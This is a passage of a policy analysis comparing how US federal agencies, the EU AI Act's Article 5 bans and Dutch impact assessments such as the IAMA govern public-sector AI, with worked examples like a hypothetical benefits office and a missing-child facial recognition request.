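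CBP changed the classification of its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". When it made the change, it erased the risk sections it had previously filled in for the tool. It published no justification, although M-25-21 generally requires one. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" when DHS decides a system is lower risk.

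In the same update, DHS did explain its decision to downgrade another system, a database that officers search when they screen visa applications and that uses facial recognition to detect fraud. DHS stated that the database works as an advanced search tool and that its results aren't a principal basis for any decision. Outsiders can dispute this reasoning, but they can't do the same for the CBP entry because it gives no reasons.

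The Transportation Security Administration moved one system the other way, upgrading its Answer Engine, a screening tool, to high-impact and filling in the risk sections. But the agency recorded that an appeal process was "not applicable", and Bowman objected that a mistake could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

### What stopped

Agencies withdrew a handful of high-impact systems between January and July 2026, counting those they retired or moved back to pre-deployment, which staff should no longer be using. DHS retired an ICE tool that scored job applicants' resumes, a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water, and the Hurricane Score. The State Department retired its pilot, and Veterans Affairs withdrew its four. Labor and NASA also reported stopping non-compliant uses but did not name them.

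None of the named withdrawals came with a public statement that the system had failed a test or lacked a required practice. The closest case is the resume tool, which ICE launched in January 2026 before finishing the pre-deployment testing and impact assessment, and had dropped by July. In between, NBC News reported that an error in an AI resume tool had sent ICE recruits to offices without training, though FedScoop could not confirm that it was the same tool. If it was, ICE may have dropped it because of that public failure rather than the assessment.

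NBC's report came out around the time DHS published its January inventory, and ICE kept the tool on its list after that.

 A mistake in January doesn't fully explain a retirement months later, and ICE's unfinished assessment could also have played a part.

The status labels aren't reliable. ICE's translation service was listed as "pre-deployment" in January, but the July inventory gave it a start date of June 2025, so agents had already been using it for months. The Coast Guard system was listed as a pilot although it had been operational since September 2024. DHS also deleted its entry for AskTSA, an assistant that sorted travellers' questions, without explaining whether staff had stopped using it. Even the four systems that Veterans Affairs withdrew are therefore only probable cases.

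The deadline's effect on paperwork is easier to show. Veterans Affairs completed its fields, and DHS filled in most of its missing risk sections. This work may have led staff to find and fix faults that nobody reported. But the license plate tool, the CBP tool and Energy's Copilot products could keep running with fewer requirements than before, and nothing in the inventories counts as a refusal.

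### Who makes the decision

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that most AI used in hiring isn't high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that this includes AI that evaluates applicants. OPM reasons that the output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, because the official's own review then supplies the justification.

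This is a reasonable account of what a careful official does, but it depends on the review being independent. Green presents evidence that people defer to automated advice even when told to check it, and a summary and a recommendation can also shape what the official looks for. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the guidance a generally positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions, but found the part about evaluating applicants the most striking. Both Anex-Ries and OPM point out that a high-impact label only requires safeguards and doesn't ban a tool.

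An agency that claims an AI's output is not a principal basis for its decisions could test that claim. Officials could decide a random sample of cases without seeing the output, and the agency could compare those decisions with the rest. If the two sets were similar, the output would probably not be a principal basis, and the tool's benefit would be saving time. If they differed, the tool would be influencing decisions, and the agency should treat it as high-impact. M-25-21 doesn't require such a test.

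The Small Business Administration (SBA) had reported no high-impact uses by April. In September, its inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying them. The agency had also left its pilot with Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans out of its inventory. Managers argued that the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent, but the inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Fraud detection is on OMB's list. The invented benefits office could make the managers' argument too, because its model only chooses which claims a caseworker checks. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

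In a second audit that month, the inspector general for the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined five AI uses and found testing documents for only one, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). IRS managers said staff had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. The agency committed to completing impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after the deadline to finish them or switch the systems off.

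The public inventories alone would not have revealed either case. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. The agency did not have to report 65 of them publicly because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects.

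## The EU AI Act's prohibited uses and their exceptions

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has banned a short list of AI uses since February 2, 2025. A US agency decides for itself whether its AI system needs safeguards, but an EU welfare office can't justify a banned system by showing that it is accurate, cheap or badly needed, because lawmakers have already settled the question of need for the whole category.

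Green similarly proposed that legislatures rule out some uses in advance. Under such a ban, nobody can win approval with a justification written to order, because no justifications are considered. But lawmakers have to define the banned uses before they see specific cases, so a great deal depends on the wording of the definition.

The list of prohibited uses grew during the negotiations. The Commission's proposal covered manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live identification by police, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic paper. Bans on predicting crime from profiles, scraping faces, reading emotions and sorting people by biometric data were added later. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give its view of the limits of each ban. The guidelines are not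 binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. Military, defence and national security uses fall outside the Act.

### Social scoring

The ban on social scoring covers AI that rates or sorts people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the score leads to worse treatment. It applies only if that treatment happens in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour.

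The Commission counts singling people out for extra fraud inspections as "worse treatment", so the ban could apply to the hypothetical benefits office even though its model only picks which claims caseworkers check. The score doesn't have to be the only cause of the worse treatment, as long as it plays a sufficiently important role in the decision.

Whether the ban applies would then depend on the data the office uses. A model that uses income and household size is probably allowed, because both bear on entitlement and the office collects them lawfully. The Commission gives the example of a banned fraud model at a welfare agency, which uses the nationality of a claimant's spouse, whether the household has an internet connection, or behaviour on social platforms. Another example closely follows the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority scores parents using low income and dual nationality,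 stops their payments and demands the money back. In the Commission's view, that meets both conditions.

If the authorities that enforce the Act check a scoring system, the burden of proof rightly falls on the provider and the deployer. They have to show that the scoring is legitimate, that the data are relevant to the setting, and that any bad treatment is proportionate. But they don't have to show that a less harmful alternative wouldn't work. The office could therefore meet all of the Commission's requirements without having considered the simpler application form.

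Governments can also strengthen their position by passing laws that specify which data are relevant to an evaluation, because the Commission gives weight to such laws. The Dutch SyRI law listed 17 categories of data. But the Commission also says the national law must comply with EU law, so the list alone wouldn't have been enough to protect SyRI. SyRI might still have fallen outside the AI Act if officials wrote its decision tree by hand, because the Act, like the American rules, doesn't cover such software.

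Two of the Commission's examples show that it can be hard for officials to predict whether the ban applies. It may apply when an asylum authority watches a refugee camp with cameras and motion sensors and rates migrants on whether they might abscond. It does not apply to a system that uses data from refugee camps, including how well people complied with the rules, to help decide who gets resettlement or a job, provided the authority follows migration law. The Commission considers those data relevant to the decision.

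### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5 bans AI that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime, but only if the assessment is based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. These traits include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

A police force could try to avoid the ban by adding one trivial fact about each person, so the Commission wants any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The clearest exception the Commission gives comes from the Act itself. Software may support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already relies on objective, verifiable facts. Such software is then classed as high-risk, which means it must meet certain requirements but is not banned.

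Three systems fall on the wrong side, in the Commission's view:

- a police tool that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status
- a tax authority's tool that picks out likely criminal tax offenders from traits such as dual nationality and number of children
- a police tool that rates children as likely offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high score

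The ban does not cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offences. It probably does not cover a reoffending score like COMPAS either, because criminal records are among the score's inputs. However, the Commission requires facts "directly linked" to a criminal activity, so one could argue that such a score is banned. Most of the scores that Wang and colleagues object to would therefore remain legal in Europe.

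The ban does change the incentives for the hypothetical benefits office. Under a necessity test, the office could improve its case by rewording its aim as catching deliberate fraud. In the EU, that could backfire because fraud is usually a crime, and a model that predicts it from claimants' characteristics alone may fall under Article 5, whereas a model that looks for mistakes in claims does not.

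### Faces, emotions and categories

The Act bans anyone from using AI to create or expand a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The ban doesn't affect a police database of custody photographs, which aren't scraped, or a database of voices. It is less clear whether the ban covers a police force that only searches a database scraped by a company, because the force isn't creating or expanding the database, though data protection law may prohibit the search anyway.

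The ban on inferring emotions applies at work and in schools, except for medical and safety reasons. A benefits helpline therefore can't use software to track how its staff feel, but Article 5 doesn't prevent it from tracking how callers feel. It also doesn't stop a border guard from using emotion recognition on an asylum seeker, though that is a high-risk use.

Several organisations asked the European Commission to extend the ban to migration. The Commission declined for now in its first yearly review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules give too little protection. That evidence could not have existed, because those rules had not started to apply. The Commission has in effect put the burden of proof on those who want the extension, although it marked the subject for further consideration.

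Article 5 also bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The law firm Wiggin quotes the Commission's example of a system that guesses social media users' sexual orientation from their photos to show them advertisements. An asylum authority that used software to infer an applicant's sexual orientation from their face would be breaking the law however well the software worked. In the Hungarian asylum case, judges had to consider reliability, consent and alternatives before reaching a similar result for a psychologist's tests.

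Age and sex are not on the list, so a camera may estimate them. Police and others may also label or filter biometric datasets that they acquired lawfully. The labelling exception is useful because a tester can't find out whether face-matching software makes more mistakes with Black people without knowing which faces in the test are theirs. The part about law enforcement is worded more loosely, and a police force could try to apply it too broadly.

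### When police may scan a crowd

Live facial recognition by police is the only practice banned in Article 5 that has a full procedure for getting permission. The Act calls it "real-time remote biometric identification", which means identifying people at a distance by comparing them with a database, without significant delay. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the current wording. The ban covers any place open to an indefinite number of people, including private property such as a shopping centre. Unlike the other bans, it applies only to use, so companies may sell these systems and a police force may buy one without having permission to use it.

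Police may use live recognition only where it is "strictly necessary" for one of three aims:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in a crime that is on the Act's list of serious offences and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

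Finding a shoplifter doesn't qualify, as Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* points out, and neither does a broad, untargeted search.

### A missing child

Suppose an eight-year-old girl disappears from a playground at three in the afternoon. A witness thinks she saw the girl near the central station with an adult, and the police want to run live facial recognition on the station's cameras. They must first complete seven steps.

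1. The country needs a law that allows the technology. Article 5 doesn't authorise any police force by itself, and a country may permit all three aims, some of them or none. If its parliament has allowed live recognition only against terrorism, the request ends here.
2. The aim must be on the list. Searching for a missing person is, so the police don't have to show that anybody abducted her.
3. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They can load the girl's photograph, but not those of everyone in the city with an outstanding warrant.
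4. The force must have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which covers the system's effects on people's rights, and registered the system in an EU database. In an emergency it may register afterwards. The Act makes no such allowance for the assessment, so a force that hasn't done one can't start.
5. The police must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if they didn't use the system, and then the same three things for its effects on the rights of everyone concerned.
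6. A judge, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, must approve the use. The police have to present objective evidence or clear indications that it is necessary and proportionate, and the approval can't go beyond what is strictly necessary in time, area and people. Here that might mean the station, until the last train, and one face.
7. The police must notify two regulators, the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. They can't take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone because of a match alone, so an officer would have to check before arresting the adult.

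Much of the protection for passers-by comes from the rule that limits the search to its target. South Wales Police accepted up to one false alert per 1,000 people, with watchlists of up to 800 faces. At that rate, 40,000 people walking through the station that evening would produce 40 false alerts. With one face on the list instead of 800, and the same match threshold, the expected number falls to about 0.05, assuming that every face on a watchlist is equally likely to cause a false match. The judge should still ask how well the software works on eight-year-olds. Article 5 doesn't list accuracy among the things to consider, but the likelihood of harm is hard to estimate without it.

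The weighing also differs from the one in *Bridges*, where the Court of Appeal refused to add up the effects on everyone scanned. Article 5 requires the judge to consider the scale of the consequences for all persons concerned, which here includes all 40,000 passengers. Few judges would hesitate to authorise the scanning when each passenger suffers a brief intrusion and a child may be in danger.

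The sixth step is to consider alternatives. Article 5 doesn't define "strictly necessary", but a judge who takes the words seriously will ask what else the police could do, such as post officers at the exits, review recorded footage or trace a phone. A few officers with a photograph may be enough at a station with two exits, but not at one with fourteen exits at rush hour. EU judges usually ask whether a less intrusive measure would be equally effective. That test is easier for the police to meet than Reed's, under which a slightly less effective alternative can still defeat the measure. The judge also depends on the police to mention the options they didn't try.

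A request to scan every station in the country should fail because the area is too wide. If the missing person were a healthy adult who had left home after an argument, finding them would still be a permitted aim, since the Act doesn't limit it to children, but the harm from not using the system would be much harder to show.

### The 24-hour rule

In a justified emergency, the police would probably start using real-time remote biometric identification without waiting for a judge's authorisation. The Act allows this if they request authorisation without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results.

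Starting before outside review is sensible when a child is missing. But many live operations last only a few hours, so a force could finish one before anyone outside it had looked at the reasons. Deleting the data afterwards comes too late for the people the cameras scanned. Losing a match does hurt the police if they need it as evidence, for example against a child's abductor, so they have some reason to be careful about calling an operation urgent.

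### The record since February 2025

A country that passes no law keeps a complete ban on live recognition. The ban is based on the data protection part of the EU treaties, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains, but Denmark and, in some circumstances, Ireland have opt-outs from such rules where they concern police cooperation. Ireland was still passing a bill to implement and enforce the AI Act in July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), a law firm briefing that does not mention live facial recognition.

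Countries that pass an enabling law must send it to the Commission within 30 days. The Commission's May 2026 review does not list these laws or count authorisations, and it names no public body that withdrew a system or dropped a purchase because of Article 5. Police may still have used the exceptions, since the figures belong in separate yearly reports. For those reports, national authorities must record how many requests judges decided and what they decided. Neither Canada nor the United States requires a public count of refusals.

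The Commission's first review of the bans was thin because there was little to assess. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline. Most participating member states saw no need to change the list of bans and said they had no practical experience with it. The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents that an OECD monitoring service had collected from January 2024 to May 2025. About 30% deserved a closer look, and two-thirds of those, roughly 750, had some bearing on the bans, including cases of live identification and emotion recognition at work. That figure is not a count of violations, since the incidents came from press reports around the world and many predate the bans.

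Enforcement also started late. The bans applied from February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from August 2, 2026, and some countries were still choosing their regulators in May 2026. For a year and a half, a public body that broke Article 5 faced little risk of action from the Act's own regulators. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that fines can now reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and calls the enforcement system highly fragmented. Each country decides how far those fines apply to its own public authorities, so a government could exempt the bodies for which the exceptions exist.

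### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

In March 2025, weeks after Article 5 took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban LGBTQ events in the name of child protection and use facial recognition to identify people who attended them. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The police banned that year's Budapest Pride, but the march went ahead in June. Organisers estimated the crowd at well over 100,000, and the police later announced that they would not pursue people for taking part.

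Identifying people for attending a banned march serves none of the three aims. Attendance is a minor offence, with a penalty far below a four-year sentence. If police had matched faces while the crowd was still marching, Hungary's law could not have made that legal, because a national law can only authorise uses within the limits of Article 5.

But police could also record a march and match the faces days later. The Act classifies this "post-remote" identification as high-risk but does not ban it. The high-risk rules will require authorisation for such searches and forbid untargeted ones with no link to a crime. Lawmakers have postponed those rules until December 2, 2027 (Shumaker, *EU AI Act*, 2026). Until then, the main European limit on identifying demonstrators afterwards is data protection law. People deciding whether to join a march are unlikely to care whether police will identify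 them the same day or a week later.

### The ban that lawmakers added in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the first changes to Article 5 in July 2026. It added bans on AI that generates sexual images of real, identifiable people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both apply from December 2, 2026. A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. National law may provide a defence for investigators who need to generate abuse material for a criminal case and for people who test a system's safeguards.

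The new bans matter little to welfare offices, but they show how the list of prohibited uses changes. Parliament and the member states agreed to the bans on May 7, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* (Fazlioglu, 2026). The Commission sent its review to the other EU institutions on May 20, describing the images covered by the new bans as a potential gap in Article 5. Political pressure brought about the change faster than the procedure for keeping the list up to date. Lawmakers left the police exceptions unchanged.

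Any change to Article 5 needs new legislation, whereas the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list on its own. This protects the bans from being quietly weakened, but it also means that a harmful new use cannot be banned until Parliament agrees.

### Too many exceptions, or too few

Digital rights groups such as EDRi and Access Now campaigned for a complete ban on live recognition in public places, and regard the exceptions as a way of legalising it. Once a city has bought cameras and software to look for missing children, using them for other purposes costs almost nothing. The phrase "foreseeable" terrorist threat is loose enough for governments to apply it much of the time. The exclusion for national security gives them another way around the ban.

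The ban on live scanning still restricts police, despite its exceptions. A European force needs a statute, a named target and a judge's approval, whereas British police look for hundreds of people at a time, choose the place themselves and need nobody's permission. The criticism that the Act restricts too little is much stronger for uses just outside the ban, such as matching faces after a demonstration or reading emotions at a border. The ban on social scoring is also weaker than its name suggests, because it does not cover an agency that uses only relevant data and treats people proportionately.

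Police complain that the Act prohibits too much. The Metropolitan Police made 173 arrests with its fixed cameras in Croydon, and Article 5 would have made that operation illegal. An EU force can't scan a station for a hundred burglary suspects, even if it deletes everybody else's data within a second. The Commission accepts that crime prediction can help forces that are short of staff. Some people who go free because of these prohibitions will hurt somebody, and the Act doesn't include an estimate of that harm.

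The size of the loss depends on how many of those suspects the police would have caught by other means, which nobody knows. The ban makes it harder to find out because it covers trials on real streets as well as routine use. An EU police force therefore can't test whether the technology catches more suspects than extra officers would. A British force could, and the results would be useful evidence for the Commission, which has to review the list of prohibited practices every year.

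## Impact assessments in European law and the Dutch record

Most of the AI that European public bodies use falls outside the Article 5 bans, but they often have to write an impact assessment before using it on people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) since 2018. The AI Act adds the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for high-risk AI, but that duty has not started yet. Only the DPIA requires a public body to consider necessity.

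### The two assessments side by side

The DPIA rules are in Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR, and the FRIA rules are in Article 27 of the AI Act.

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must complete it | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, if they use high-risk AI |
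| Description | The processing and its purposes | The process in which the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often |
| Need | Whether the processing is necessary and proportionate | Not on the list |
| Alternatives | Only as part of necessity | Not on the list |
| Benefits | Only as part of proportionality | Not on the list |
| Harm | Risks to people's rights and freedoms | The groups affected and the specific risks of harm to them |
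| Safeguards | Measures to deal with the risks | Human oversight, and plans for when harm occurs, including complaints |
| Who sees it | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority, in nearly all cases |
| Who can refuse | The data protection authority | Nobody at this stage |

Systems for running critical infrastructure don't need a FRIA, according to the 2024 text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*.

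### Necessity in a DPIA

An organisation writing a DPIA has to justify its processing of personal data, which is not quite the same as justifying the system. Guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2017 connect necessity to having a lawful basis, collecting no more data than the purpose requires and not keeping it too long. The invented benefits office could show that the model uses each of its data fields and reasonably conclude that the processing is necessary for choosing claims to check. The office would consider the simpler application form only if it had defined its purpose as reducing wrong payments. Canada's federal policy has a similar gap, since departments must show that they need the data but not that they need the system.

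Police forces complete their data protection impact assessments under a separate EU directive, which doesn't list necessity and proportionality among the required contents. Other data protection rules still require police to need the data, but they don't have to explain that need in the assessment.

The DPIA's main strength is that the data protection authority can ban the processing. An organisation must consult the authority before it starts if a high risk remains after it has planned its safeguards. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six. But the organisation judges whether the remaining risk is high. If the benefits office decides that a caseworker's review of each flagged claim makes the risk acceptable, it doesn't have to send the authority anything. Green's evidence on human oversight suggests that such confidence is often misplaced. The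 GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish their DPIAs either, so one that underestimates the risk may go unread.

In *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to a letter of June 2026, the Dutch interior ministry (BZK) told parliament that a DPIA is compulsory whenever an agency uses personal data to select people automatically by risk. Dutch public bodies therefore can't avoid a DPIA by deciding that their fraud model is low-risk. The ministry recommends reviewing the DPIA every three years even if nothing has changed.

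### What the FRIA leaves out

The benefits office could complete a FRIA without mentioning the form. It would describe how caseworkers use the scores, how often the model runs, which claimants it affects, the risk of wrongly stopping someone's payments, who supervises the model, and how claimants can complain. It wouldn't have to state how many more errors the model finds than caseworkers do, because the required contents don't include a system's advantages. Without them, a reader can't weigh the harms against the advantages to judge proportionality.

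One defence of this is that the DPIA already covers need. Nearly every system that scores people uses personal data, so a deployer will usually have to do both assessments. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces the 2024 text, in which the FRIA complements the DPIA. An updated wording, in *Article 27*, also lets deployers refer to or copy in the relevant parts of the DPIA. That saves work, but it can't supply a comparison with alternatives that the DPIA lacks. A police force could complete both assessments without writing anything about need.

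The deployer has to send its results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks AI systems on the market. Mishcon de Reya's text includes an exemption for certain cases, which the Act limits to exceptional reasons such as public security. Article 27 doesn't require the authority's approval, so the deployer can start using the system as soon as it has sent the results. The authority can still act later if the system turns out to be dangerous. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed barring deployers from using a system if they couldn't find a way to mitigate its risks, but that rule isn't in the final Act.

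Deployers can also reduce the work by relying, in similar cases, on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, which knows the software but not the office's other options. Under Recital 96 of the 2024 Act, deployers "could" involve independent experts and representatives of the people affected, but they don't have to. The Act does require public bodies to put a summary of the findings in an EU database, though the entries for policing, migration and asylum are not public.

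### Dates and the missing template

The FRIA duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed it through an amending regulation that took effect on July 27. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for policing, education and hiring. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, they apply from 2028.

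The 2024 Act gave providers and deployers of systems that public authorities already use longer to comply, until August 2, 2030, unless a significant change to a system's design brings it under the rules sooner. It's unclear how a duty to assess a system before its first use applies to one that has been running for years. At best, an agency would assess an old system only after paying for it and training staff to use it. DPIAs remain compulsory during the delay.

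The European Commission's AI Office must produce the FRIA template, and deployers must submit the completed template with their results. On June 12, 2026, the Dutch interior ministry was still waiting for the template and expected it around the middle of the year. The AI Office could easily add a question on alternatives, but it has little reason to ask for more than Article 27 requires, because the template is meant to simplify compliance.

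### From the childcare benefits scandal to the IAMA

The Netherlands started earlier because of the childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, the tax authorities used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores but had no information about why the scores were high. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authorities had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

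The tax authorities could easily have named a problem for the model to solve. In 2013, Dutch politicians were demanding action after news that Bulgarian gangs had been collecting Dutch benefits. The authorities would have found it harder to explain why they needed applicants' nationality, or why simpler checks wouldn't have caught the gangs. But even a good assessment of the model would have left in place the harsh repayment law, which did much of the damage.

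As the scandal grew, the interior ministry commissioned Utrecht University to develop an assessment covering all fundamental rights, not only privacy. It is called the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), or FRAIA in English. According to *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024), the university tested it in early 2021 with Amsterdam, Rotterdam, the national identity data office and the tax administration itself.

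In 2022 the lower house passed a motion asking the government to require an IAMA before any public body uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A 2023 motion asked for the same for all high-risk algorithms in central government, plus an entry in the public Algorithm Register. The government has met these requests only in part. According to a letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, central government agreed in 2022 to assess the human rights impact of high-risk AI with the IAMA or a similar tool, but only for new systems. The letter also states that public bodies are themselves responsible for assessing the effects on fundamental rights.

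### The opening questions

Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, published the second version in February 2026. A team of four to seven people, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, works through it together in about five hours of meetings. The first part has the heading "Why?", and the team has to finish it before discussing the technology. In translation and slightly shortened, its main questions are:

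- What prompted the development of the algorithm, and what problem should it solve?
- What is the main goal, and what are the secondary goals?
- Which public values might the algorithm serve, and which might it harm?
- Does Article 5 of the AI Act ban it?
- Does it carry out a legal task, and on what legal basis?
- Who has final responsibility for it?
- Is there an exit strategy if the algorithm is no longer wanted or needed?

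The assessment starts with the problem, as Srinivasan and Laird recommend, and asks about an exit strategy, which is unusual among government assessments. But its opening question already assumes that there will be an algorithm. The benefits office could answer that it developed the model because caseworkers miss errors, without saying why it chose a model.

The full necessity test comes much later, in the fourth part. The team must answer whether it could reach its goals without the algorithm and whether other usable instruments would affect fundamental rights less. It then decides whether using the algorithm is reasonable, given the alternatives and the seriousness of the harm. If it isn't, the team must stop and go "back to the drawing board", so the test can end in a decision not to deploy. If someone taking part thought of the simpler form, the benefits office would have to explain in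 writing why it preferred the model.

However, the team can skip these questions if specific laws or court rulings already settle whether the algorithm's effect on rights is justified. Data protection law is one such law, so a team could decide that its DPIA has dealt with the matter, although the DPIA only covers the need for the data. Necessity comes up again in one line of a summary in the closing part, but a team that skipped the questions may have nothing to write there.

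Gerards and colleagues also say that an algorithm that seriously restricts a right must be very effective and have no real alternative. If the restriction is light, the team doesn't need to search very hard for alternatives. This sensibly limits the work, but the team that wants the algorithm also decides how serious the restriction is.

At the end, the team writes advice on whether to use the algorithm and under what conditions. A senior official or politician then decides, without needing approval from outside the organisation, and must consciously accept or reject the remaining risks.

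### Fifteen trials

In 2023 the interior ministry had Utrecht University and a government technology team guide public bodies through the IAMA. They first invited only municipalities, but too few applied, so they invited other public bodies too and still struggled to find enough. The fifteen that took part included seven municipalities, the tax administration, the military police and the education inspectorate.

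Straatman et al. report that participants who had doubted the IAMA's usefulness came away pleased and valued hearing from colleagues in other professions. They also found it slow and often couldn't tell whether an answer was good enough. But all the participants had volunteered, which Straatman et al. note made it less likely that anyone would bring a very controversial algorithm.

Almost all the participants brought an algorithm that they had already developed or were already using, so the team answering "Why?" was explaining an earlier decision, often one that other people had made. But teams that start sooner may not have decided enough to answer the questions properly, a problem that an outside developer called a "catch-22". Completing the form twice, as Canada requires, would help. The first assessment would settle whether to build the system, and the second whether the finished system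 works.

According to Straatman and colleagues, a team that finds an algorithm unnecessary or too harmful to rights has a reason to change or stop it, but a good result doesn't mean that the organisation should go ahead. Some organisations hadn't thought beforehand about why they were doing the assessment, so for them the trial was more of an introduction to the IAMA. Straatman and colleagues advise deciding in advance what the completed form is for and who will receive it.

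The trials can't show whether the IAMA stops bad projects. Utrecht University did not, in principle, have access to the completed forms, and the findings don't name any algorithm that an organisation dropped. In some trials, ethical problems were serious enough that the team took the case back to the people responsible, but Straatman and colleagues don't report what those people decided. The best-known Dutch refusal, Amsterdam's decision to drop its Smart Check welfare model, came after a trial on real applications.

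### Ten completed assessments

Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) read completed IAMA forms. They work for a consultancy that the interior ministry hired to evaluate the IAMA. The ministry invited dozens of organisations to take part, and five sent in ten IAMAs between them, all using the first version of the form. The evaluators checked whether each of the 570 answers responded to the question and gave reasons, but not whether it was true.

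| Part of the IAMA | Complete | Adequate | Incomplete | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| What? (data and algorithm) | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| How? (use and oversight) | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| Human rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Four of the ten IAMAs were good, and the other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often only a few keywords. In the human rights part, the necessity test was the section most often left incomplete, mainly because teams hadn't looked into alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. In three IAMAs, Blijden and colleagues couldn't tell what problem the algorithm was meant to solve. A team can't compare solutions without a clear problem, so those three IAMAs could not have meaningfully answered whether the algorithm was needed.

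To show that their algorithm was effective, some teams argued only that it improved on the old way of working. The American OMB memo of 2025 allows the same weak comparison. The better IAMAs gave evidence that the algorithm worked and compared it with alternatives that didn't involve technology, which shows that the form can work as a necessity test when a team takes it seriously.

These ten are probably better than average, because organisations chose which ones to send. Ten is also too few to generalise from, as Blijden and colleagues stress. A poor form doesn't prove that the discussion was poor. All five organisations reported that the IAMA had started conversations about ethics that they had previously had much less often or not at all.

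The organisations' privacy assessments were more consistent. Blijden and colleagues received six, all reasonable to excellent, even where the same organisation had rushed its IAMA. Staff have had years of practice with data protection law and can turn to a regulator's guidance. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. The comparison suggests that public bodies write better assessments when the law requires them and a regulator explains what a good one looks like. The evidence is weak, since the two forms also differ in difficulty, but it gives some reason to expect FRIAs to be better than IAMAs, although the FRIA's questions still don't cover whether a system is needed.

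Answers to questions about bias were especially mixed. Some teams described the quality of their data, others listed the indicators they used, and others discussed discrimination. The Selectiviteitsscan, which two Dutch government research bodies and the employee insurance agency UWV developed in 2025, could give teams firmer evidence to report. It tests selection algorithms for unequal treatment by linking an agency's data to national statistics on characteristics such as migration background, without showing the agency that sensitive information. The Ministerie van BZK reports that UWV has tried it on a system that scans the job applications of people on unemployment benefit. The tool can also detect unequal treatment when staff choose cases themselves, so an agency could compare its model with its caseworkers.

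### Counting the systems

In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and performance, published the first broad count of AI in central government in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*. All 70 organisations it surveyed replied, reporting 433 AI systems that they used or had used, of which 167 were still experiments. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and had entered only 5% in the Algorithm Register.

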